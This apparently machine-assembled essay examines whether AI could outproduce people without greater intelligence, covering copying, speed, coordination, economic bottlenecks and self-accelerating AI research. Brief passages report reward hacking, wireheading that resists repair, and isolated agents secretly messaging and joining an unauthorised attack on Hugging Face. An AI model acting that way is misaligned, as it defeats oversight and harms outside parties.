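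In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) measured the effect among young scientists in the Netherlands. They compared applicants who had narrowly won an early-career grant with others who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had given the two groups nearly the same scores, but over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding, a difference of about €180,000.

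Part of the gap arose because scientists who narrowly missed the grant applied for less funding afterwards. Luck and persistence are therefore hard to separate, because a rejection that was largely a matter of chance led some people to stop trying. In Shockley's model, a scientist who stops submitting produces nothing.

Luck also affects which work becomes important. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang, Deville and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. In their model, a paper's impact is luck, which varies from paper to paper, multiplied by a personal factor that stays stable throughout a career. Scientists who publish more have more chances of a hit, so a less able scientist who writes 200 papers can easily have a bigger success than a more able one who writes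 20.

Ability still matters despite luck and the Matthew effect. If ability even slightly improves someone's chance of winning a first grant, the Matthew effect will enlarge that edge just as it enlarges good luck. Luck also largely averages out across many people, so a funder who backs a thousand brilliant scientists should get close to the average return on their ability, even though any one of them may produce nothing.

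## The argument that machines could use intelligence more productively

Fatigue, boredom, an unsuitable job or a rejected grant application can each stop a very able person from producing much, and none of them is a lack of intelligence. Someone who builds a machine may be able to leave some of these obstacles out. The argument that machines could get more from the same intelligence rests on this idea:

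1. Output depends on ability and on other factors, such as working hours, knowledge, effort and cooperation.
2. In people, biology or circumstance fixes many of those factors.
3. In a machine, designers can choose them.
4. So a machine no more intelligent than a person could produce more.

The studies of people support the starting point, since ability accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in rated performance at work. But the rest includes luck and errors in supervisors' ratings, which designers cannot turn into output. The argument also depends on designers being able to improve one factor without making another worse, at a price someone would pay. The list leaves out this assumption, and most of the objections concern it.

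The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined "uploads", software copies of particular people's brains, and worked out how they would affect the labour market. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveyed the advantages that any mind running on a computer might have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten such advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reprinted the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

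Two recent versions of this argument come closest to the question Carrier's commenter asked. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argued that millions or billions of fast copies of a system about as intelligent as a typical person could together amount to superintelligence. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in 2026 that AI could greatly raise productivity without being much smarter than people, because it combines humanlike intelligence with a computer's capacity for data.

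Whether these machines would be "no more intelligent" depends on the definition of intelligence. Sotala defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a machine that achieves more because it is faster or remembers more is more intelligent, so using intelligence more productively is no different from having more of it. Sotala partly avoids this problem with a broader term, "optimization power", which also covers a mind's resources and allies.

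Comparing a person and a machine with the same test score avoids this problem, but if the machine has far more speed and memory, it must be worse at something else the test measures. Many ability tests are timed, and a good memory helps with reasoning questions, so the machine would otherwise score higher. That weakness could matter at work.

### Longer hours and faster thinking

A full-time employee works about 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a machine that never stopped would run for 4.9 times as long. Bostrom pointed out that brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors don't. Very long weeks added little to the munitions workers' output, but the last hour of a machine's 168-hour week should be as productive as the first.

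A machine's longer hours don't necessarily make its work cheaper. An employer can already get round-the-clock work from people by hiring several shifts, and someone who rents computing by the hour pays 4.9 times as much for 4.9 times the hours. The gain is larger for a company that owns its hardware, which would otherwise sit idle at night, and for jobs that suffer when one worker hands them over to another. But if a person has to check the machine's work, its overnight output has to wait until morning.

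Speed is harder to compare. According to Bostrom's list, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times as fast. But the brain carries out a vast number of operations at once, so it doesn't follow that a machine thinks 10 million times as fast. The online essay *How smart could a superintelligence get?* claims that the laws of physics allow minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, but not that anyone has built one. Much smaller differences would still be useful. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster than another gains more than a month every year.

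How much a faster mind gets done depends on how much of the job is thinking. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up a fraction *f* of a job by a factor of *n*:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Sotala applies Amdahl's law to computer programs, but it also works for a research project. Suppose a chemist spends 80% of a project reading, thinking and writing, and the rest waiting for reactions and deliveries. Thinking ten times as fast would make the whole project about 3.6 times as fast. Thinking a thousand times as fast would make it only about 5 times as fast, because the waiting takes as long as before.

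A standard reply to Amdahl's law, which Sotala attributes to the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The fast chemist could likewise run several projects at once, or spend the spare time working out which experiment is most worth doing. That helps if the laboratory has room for more experiments.

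Colleagues can also hold a fast worker back. Hanson thought most learning on the job comes from watching and working with other people. Early uploads would have colleagues who worked at ordinary human speed, so running the uploads much faster might not be worth the cost of the hardware.

### Copying a trained worker

People take two or three decades to become productive, depending on the job, and Sotala cites estimates that American parents spend $216,000 to $252,000 raising a child to 18. Society has to pay again for every new worker, but the owner of a trained machine can copy it and so pays for the training only once. If a system cost $1 billion to train and 100,000 copies were running, the training would cost $10,000 per copy. With a million copies, it would cost $1,000 per copy.

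Customers might not get all of that saving. Hanson compared the economics of training uploads to those of software, which companies sell for far more than it costs to make another copy because they have to recover their development costs.

Copying would also change how employers choose workers. An employer hiring people has to rely on weak predictions of how well they will do. With copying, the employer could try out a hundred candidates and fill every position with copies of the one that did the best work. The copies would have the original's knowledge, persistence and judgement as well as its intelligence, so the employer wouldn't need to know which of these produced the good results.

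If a scientist's best paper owed a lot to chance, copies of that scientist would on average do less well than the original's record suggests, because they would not have the same luck. Copying the best performer should therefore work better in jobs where a worker's results are consistent than in science, where the differences between workers are larger but luck plays a bigger part.

Hanson has described two ways the market might choose whom to copy. In a 2008 exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he expected companies to choose people mainly for their sanity and "high-wage abilities". In his 1994 essay, he stressed price. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer willing to be copied as long as each copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Copying would continue until lawyers' wages fell to nearly the lowest any such upload would accept,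 and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. That person might be a rather ordinary lawyer who was happy to live on very little.

The choice is simpler for today's AI because companies copy a trained model rather than a person. But the same economics limits how many copies are worth running. Sotala notes that owners profit from adding copies only until another copy earns no more than it costs to maintain. Total output could be enormous by then, even though the last copy added almost no profit.

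The main problem with copies is that they share weaknesses. Suppose three people check a document and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of the errors will get past all three. If three copies of one system check it and all have the same blind spots, the second and third will catch nothing that the first missed, and 10% will get through. If every copy misses half of the errors that any one copy misses, about 5% will get through, however many copies the owner adds.

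Shared weaknesses matter more in some jobs than in others. Hanson expected a large family of copies to do worse in creative work because they would have less diversity of thought. He thought having many standardised workers might even be an advantage in contract law, because clients would know what they were getting.

### Memory and learning from experience

According to Bostrom, people can hold only about four or five items in working memory at once, and they pass on what they know slowly, through teaching and practice. He imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each one knows whatever any other has learned. Genewein and colleagues add that copies of the same model could directly share the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. If a thousand such copies were at work, each could gain a thousand hours of experience in an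 hour.

Smith thinks a computer's capacity for data could help companies with know-how that nobody has written down. His example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody fully knows how Zeiss makes them so smooth, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, some of whom don't realise they are using them.

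Smith suggests that a less efficient company, such as an American refiner of rare earths, could use smart glasses, gloves and sensors to record what its workers do. An AI could then combine the recordings and suggest small changes to the process. Many would fail, but the company would keep the ones that worked and try again. Smith thinks the machine would need to handle a lot of data quickly, but would not need to be smarter than the engineers.

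He also speculates that some parts of nature or society follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to understand or explain but that a machine could still use. His main example is language, since AI systems learned to write fluently although linguists never found simple rules for it. The idea that turbulence or economics works the same way is a guess.

Current AI systems, however, learn little from their own work. Genewein and colleagues describe the usual method as training a model and then freezing its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. A frozen model can look things up or read notes from an earlier session, but it doesn't build up skill the way an employee does. Genewein and colleagues regard continual learning as one of the capabilities AI still needs to reach human level.

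This gap could be a serious disadvantage if, as Hunter argued, intelligence helps people at work mainly by helping them learn the job. A frozen model has extensive general knowledge, but if it doesn't learn how a particular office or refinery works, it gets no further benefit from being good at learning, and someone has to supply the local knowledge each time.

Sharing recordings doesn't fully solve the problem either. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. Suppose a refinery operator opens a valve because of a smell that the sensors don't record, and a gauge happens to read high each time. A machine that learned from the recordings would rely on the gauge and open the valve at the wrong times. Testing changes, as Smith proposes, would reveal the mistake, but each test takes as long as the chemical reactions do.

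### Effort and motivation

People may not try as hard on an ordinary working day as they do in a short test, but a machine could work at its best every time. It could also match its effort to the task. Many current systems can use more computing on a hard question, by reasoning for longer or trying several answers, and very little on an easy one.

Extra attempts help most when there is a way to identify a good answer. If a system solves a type of problem 30% of the time, and a reliable test shows which answers are right, five independent attempts raise the chance of success to 83%. A programmer may have such a test, but there is usually none for a business plan, so someone still has to choose among the five plans. The system also needs a way to judge which tasks are hard, or it will waste effort on easy ones and answer difficult ones too quickly.

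Designers can also choose what a machine works towards. Sotala points out that people procrastinate, get bored and burn out, and that designers of an artificial mind might not need to include boredom at all. For uploads, he cites the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that owners could save a copy of a rested, keen worker and go back to it whenever the current one gets tired.

Human data give a rough idea of how much output might rise with better motivation. If conscientiousness correlates at 0.20 with performance, someone 3 SD above the mean in conscientiousness should average 0.6 SD above the mean in performance. In a complex job, where the SD of output is 48% of the average, that means about 29% more output. This is a substantial gain, though much smaller than the gain from longer hours. The estimate assumes that the relation stays the same among extremely conscientious people, and a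 machine that doesn't get bored might be outside the human range altogether.

A machine's motivation comes from training, which rewards whatever its designers can measure. If they reward a programming system for passing tests, it may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. If it learns to tamper, more persistence would make things worse. Sotala describes an extreme case called wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. It may then no longer want to be repaired. A lazy employee produces less than they could, but a tireless machine with a slightly wrong goal can produce a lot of work that nobody wants.

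### Working together

Large groups of people work together badly because members have their own interests and are tempted to let others do the work. Bostrom thought a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one shared goal, would avoid these problems. Copies might also understand each other more easily. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an artificial chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

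Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built an economic model that separates how good workers are at their tasks from how well they coordinate. In their simplest example, the output per worker of a firm with *m* workers is:

output per worker = *L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

*L* is the firm's competence at its tasks, and *c* measures how well its members coordinate. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of coordination, which keeps growing with the size of the firm as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is therefore highest at a certain size:

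best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

When *c* is 0.75, as it is for most workers in the example, the best size is six. If *c* rises to 0.99, the best size rises to 174 and output per worker almost doubles, even though nobody has become better at the tasks. If *c* is above 1, there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues think AI could cross this threshold, because copies of an AI can pass on their complete working state, whereas people have to summarise what they know.

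In the same model, shared weaknesses can cancel the benefits of copying. In one example, coders score 9 in coding and 1 in writing, writers score the reverse, and every firm needs both skills. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which falls sharply if either is low. A firm of six coders has a competence of 1.8 and produces 5.0 units per person, while a firm of three coders and three writers has a competence of 5 and produces 13.8 units per person.

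Suppose that an AI scores 3 in both skills and coordinates as well as the people do. It is more competent than any of these people working alone, but a firm of six copies produces only 8.3 units per copy, well below the mixed human team's output per person. Imas and colleagues call the human team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". The comparison depends on their assumption that only one type of AI exists. A company that could rent one system for coding and another for writing would have mosaic intelligence too.

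Imas and colleagues make clear that the formula is a way of thinking about the problem, not a measurement. The evidence they cite suggests that current systems are still well below the threshold. In research from 2025, groups of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks in several benchmarks, and adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. These results are over a year old, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown similarly attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer.

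Copies may not share a goal for long, either. Hanson doubted that copies of one person would cooperate closely, pointing out that even twins fight. Shulman replied that an owner could choose loyal people, test their copies thoroughly and regularly return them to a saved state. Part of this plan already applies to current AI models by default. They are frozen, which prevents them from learning but also helps to keep copies alike, because each copy starts every new task from the same state.

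Agents that cooperate well may also cooperate on the wrong thing. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages. They came to share false beliefs about how the test was graded, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### One weak factor can cancel the rest

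In Shockley's model, moderate advantages in several factors multiply into a large one. A machine that works twice as fast as a person and for 4.9 times as long makes nearly ten times as many attempts. But weaknesses multiply too, so the machine loses this advantage if its work is acceptable only a tenth as often as the person's.

Long tasks make this worse because small failure rates compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an error at any step ruins the result, and the machine gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is 90%, and at 95% it is less than 1%. A small difference in reliability that might hardly show on a test of short questions can therefore determine whether a system is useful for long projects.

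The owner can make a machine's results more reliable by having it repeat failed work. If the machine has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 100-step task right, and someone checks only the final result, it will need 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If someone checks after every ten steps and the machine repeats only the failed batches, it will need about 111 steps, but 11 checks instead of about three. Which method is cheaper depends on how much checking costs relative to computing.

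This calculation assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success. If the machine fails because it misunderstands something, it and its copies may make the same error every time. A different system or a person would then have to take over.

Mistakes in real work are often less damaging, because workers notice and correct them. People would finish few long projects otherwise. If a machine makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. On long tasks, teaching a system to notice and correct its own errors can help as much as making it ten times less likely to err.

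### Running costs and energy

Running an AI system for longer, running more copies of it or giving it more attempts takes more computing, which costs money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task each year to a quarter or less of what it was the year before. If the cost kept falling to a quarter each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. They caution that more advanced systems may need much more computing, so the cost of using the best available system could fall far more slowly, or not at all.

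Better software is a particularly clear example of getting more output from the same equipment. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so software alone roughly doubled the speed every year. Speedups this large are rare, but people have no equivalent way to rewrite how their brains work.

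The brain's great advantage is its low energy use. It runs on roughly 20 watts, so a consultant's brain uses about 30 watt-hours on a report that takes an hour and a half. The brain also needs energy outside working hours, and spreading the whole year's use over 1,800 hours of work raises the figure for the report to about 146 watt-hours.

Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, the 30 watt-hours used by the consultant's brain would power 125 prompts. If a machine could write the report with as much computing as 50 prompts, it would use 12 watt-hours, less than half as much as the brain. But if the client accepted only one of every ten reports, the machine would use 120 watt-hours for each accepted report, four times as much as the brain.

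The result therefore depends on the task. A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers with almost no energy, while a person might need five minutes and nearly 2 watt-hours. The machine also uses far less energy to answer a factual question that would take a person ten minutes to look up. On a long project with many failed attempts, the brain may use less, and the machine may never produce an acceptable result however much energy it uses. Counting the energy for training would make machines look less efficient, by an amount that depends on how many people use each model.

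For a single task, energy hardly affects the price. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 120 watt-hours costs less than 2 cents, while the consultant charges $75. Energy matters much more for how many copies can run at once. If each copy drew a kilowatt, a million of them would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, compared with 20 megawatts for a million human brains.

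## How much output more intelligence can add

A machine that works longer hours or runs in many copies can produce more without being more intelligent. Carrier's doubt was about intelligence itself, and some AI researchers and economists now defend a similar doubt for reasons unrelated to IQ scores. Some outcomes may be so hard to predict that even a far better mind could hardly predict them better than a trained person. Output also requires things besides thinking, and a better thinker may run short of those sooner.

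### Is there an upper limit to intelligence?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, made the most direct case for a limit in posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and thought people were wrong to picture it as a quantity like height, which can always increase. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. He thought smart individuals were not quite at the limit yet.

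*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, meaning the ratio of skill gained to experience used. By that definition, someone who learns a game in ten hours is more intelligent than a program that needs a thousand years of practice to play it equally well. This efficiency must have some limit, because nobody can learn more from an experience than it contains.

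How much the limit matters depends on how close people are to it. A perfect engine could go 2.5 times as far on the same fuel as one that turns 40% of the fuel's energy into motion, but only 11% further than one that turns 90% into motion. Nobody has measured where people fall on the equivalent scale for learning, so the comparison to a nearly round ball is a conjecture.

Machines have passed the best humans at chess and now at some mathematics. Noahpinion reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. This is consistent with Chollet's view, since he expected machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall. A system that has read more mathematics than anyone could in a lifetime may still learn less efficiently than a good graduate student.

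But if machines can outdo every mathematician while learning less efficiently than people, a limit on learning efficiency isn't a limit on output. Chollet answered that people can get most of the same advantages from external tools. But the mathematicians who failed to settle the conjecture already had libraries, colleagues and, in later decades, computers.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict well

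The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower argument about particular tasks. They think chess is unusual because human limitations hold players back so much. In many other tasks, they say, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and trained people are already close to the best possible performance. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research.

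Forecasting shows what irreducible error means. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the score will on average be:

expected score = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Skill can reduce only the first term. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. The expected score is 0.25 for someone who says 50%, 0.17 for a trained forecaster who says 70%, and 0.16 for a perfect forecaster who says 80%. The trained forecaster has made eight-ninths of the possible improvement, so a superintelligent machine could add only the last ninth.

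Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted by a reader on their site, AI Snake Oil, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes both predictions. The second covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, so a machine that changed people's minds about a tax policy would not refute it.

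In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI systems with people on the same questions, reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best AI system. By extending the trend, the institute projected that AI systems would catch up around November 2026. These scores are a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. But catching up would be consistent with the prediction. A clear lead over teams of good forecasters would refute it, by showing that the best people had been further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

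The irreducible part also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with better polls faces less uncertainty about an election, and an intelligent system might work out which polls to run. But in a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future, so more data helps only slowly. If errors double every two days, halving the measurement error extends a useful forecast by two days, and making the error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* applies the same reasoning to politics and quotes the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect" on the impossibility of precise forecasts over very long periods.

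A small gain in accuracy can still be worth a lot. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets makes $4,000 on average from a thousand $100 bets, while someone who wins 50% breaks even on average. So output measured in money may keep growing even where accuracy has almost stopped improving.

Much valuable work involves searching for a solution, such as an engineering design or a mathematical proof, rather than predicting a fixed and noisy future. Chance may affect how long the search takes, but it doesn't limit how good the result can be. The argument from irreducible error is therefore convincing for elections but much weaker for invention, which was Carrier's subject. In medical research, Narayanan's example of a knowledge limit, the obstacle is that somebody has to run the experiments.

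### When thinking is only part of the work

Amdahl's law describes this obstacle: however fast a scientist thinks, the experiments take as long as before. How much faster the whole project gets depends on how much of it is thinking:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times as fast | Thinking 10 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
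| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If thinking takes half the time on a project, more intelligence can at most double the project's speed, as long as the other half takes the same time. Each further increase in thinking speed also helps less. If thinking takes 90% of the time, making it ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast, but a second tenfold increase makes the project only another 1.7 times as fast.

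In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, listed several limits on the returns to intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, which limits how fast experiments on them can run. Some fields lack data, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, and physical laws rule some things out. Legislation, people's habits and the time clinical trials take also slow progress.

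Amodei nevertheless expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By the formula, progress can be ten times as fast only if the steps that AI can't shorten take up no more than a tenth of the present time. It would be surprising if this were true of drug development with trials as they are now. Amodei expected that intelligence would make it possible to get around many of the obstacles over time, so his forecast depends on shortening the slow steps as well as on faster thinking.

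### Economies with weak links

Economists use a more general version of the same formula for whole economies. Suppose that a share *s* of spending goes on tasks that machines take over, that machines then supply *k* times as much of those tasks, and that the supply of everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by:

[(1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When *σ* is 0.5, output follows Amdahl's law exactly. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so at that value even an unlimited supply of free software would raise GDP by only about 2%.

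The limit depends heavily on *σ*. If machines supply unlimited amounts of half the tasks, output can rise by at most 26% when *σ* is 0.25, but it can double when *σ* is 0.5 and rise 16-fold when *σ* is 0.8. When *σ* is 1 or more, there is no limit. People who agree about what AI can do may therefore expect very different gains in output because they assume different values of *σ*.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this kind of model in 2019 to study AI as a form of automation. They found that bottlenecks could hold growth back even as automation spread, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Francois (2019) explains why automation has a limited effect in their model before full automation. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a growing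 share of their wealth on whatever machines can't yet make, so the tasks that machines do best become a smaller part of the economy.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a more detailed model to American data and concluded that most past growth came from machines taking over new tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at their actual rate. This suggests that extra machine intelligence adds most when it lets machines take over tasks from people, and much less when it improves machines' performance on tasks they already do well.

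Jones and Tonetti project that growth will speed up for at least fifty years, but slowly. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, the model produces infinite income around 2060, which means it is no longer useful at that point. Jones (2026) gives an intuitive reason for the delay in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

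The results are preliminary, and the historical estimates rest partly on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to establish which tasks had been automated in which year. The more important disagreement is about timing. In the fastest scenario Jones considers, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then because automation could come sooner than Jones allows for. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), also attributes much of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

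### Ways around a bottleneck

These limits assume that faster thinking leaves the slow part of the work unchanged, but a better thinker may need fewer experiments. If a project's time is split evenly between thinking and experiments, making the thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast. If better planning also cuts the time spent on experiments to a fifth, the project goes 6.7 times as fast.

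AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, often makes it unnecessary to find a protein's shape in the laboratory, which could take months or years. But it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had already worked out in laboratories. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, says that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but "doesn't produce new facts." Intelligence can therefore save far more experiments in a field that already has good data than in one that doesn't.

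Better choice of projects can also save time. In Shockley's account of scientific output, thinking of a good problem and knowing when to stop are separate hurdles, and a scientist who does both well wastes fewer years. Some early evidence suggests that AI systems are improving at such choices. Anthropic compared its Claude models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and choosing a better next step doesn't guarantee a better project.

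People can also move to the tasks that machines can't do. In an economy with two equally important tasks, *σ* at 0.5 and half the workers on each task, output doubles if machines supply unlimited amounts of one task. It doubles again only if the workers whom machines replaced all move to the other task and do it equally well. Radiologists retrained as nurses would relieve a shortage of nurses, for example, but retraining takes years.

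Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the subject with Hanson, questioned whether returns to thinking fall at all. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although large brains use a lot of energy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that natural selection would not have kept enlarging them if the benefits had quickly diminished. He also noted that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and share much of their structure, yet humans can do vastly more.

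The evidence from evolution counts against a sharp plateau in the benefits of intelligence somewhere below the human level. But it shows only that the benefits of a larger brain outweighed the drawbacks, and those benefits could have been steadily shrinking. Natural selection also favors having more surviving children than one's rivals, and outwitting a rival needn't add anything to total output. Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of generations, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

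### Does AI research speed itself up?

Chollet's upper limit, irreducible error and Amdahl's law all concern the level of output that people or machines could reach with more intelligence, not how fast output grows. If AI doubled output over ten years and then had no further effect, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth for that decade only. Growth would keep accelerating only if the extra output helped produce still more intelligence. Jones and Tonetti's model covers both the level and the growth of output, which may be why people cite it against claims about either.

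In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan gives two reasons to doubt that intelligence can keep increasing itself. He argues that people with high IQs don't get smarter over time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. The comparison with people is weak, because AI researchers do rewrite AI systems, while psychologists can't edit their own brains. Self-improvement would surely level off eventually, but that could happen after a 20% improvement or a thousandfold one.

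Research has had diminishing returns in industries from farming to semiconductors, where researchers have had to put in more and more effort to keep productivity growing at a steady rate. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of making further progress. AI could supply that capacity.

Cunningham and his colleagues asked whether AI already supplies enough of it. They defined self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training hardware. In their model it happens if:

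return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimated the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Each year, developers have needed only about a third as much computing as the year before to train a system of a given ability, so algorithms have become about three times as efficient annually. Companies' research staff and computing have also roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Each doubling of efficiency raises that score by about 4.5 points.

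If research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, a doubling of efficiency must lead to a doubling of effort. Spread over 4.5 points, this means each point must raise research effort by about 15%, the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff estimated it themselves and because labour is only one of the things research needs.

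The conclusion that AI progress doesn't yet sustain itself is reasonable, but it depends on rough numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But technical workers in a different survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the 16 points is about 4% per point, which is too low whether efficiency rises threefold or tenfold each year.

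The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the next point could help more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

If acceleration begins, it may be brief. AI helps most with tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. If the code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. Training an AI system involves many such steps, and the parts that AI can't improve would eventually make up most of the cost, just as experiments take up most of a project once thinking is fast.

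*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low branches. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has looked for this pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

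In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of Cunningham's team say they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But faster AI research might not raise output much elsewhere. A system could keep getting better at improving its own training without getting much better at medicine or management, where results are harder to check and data are scarcer.

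Some of the remaining obstacles are political. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a more intelligent AI system might not have changed the opponents' minds.

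## What AI systems produce in trials and at work

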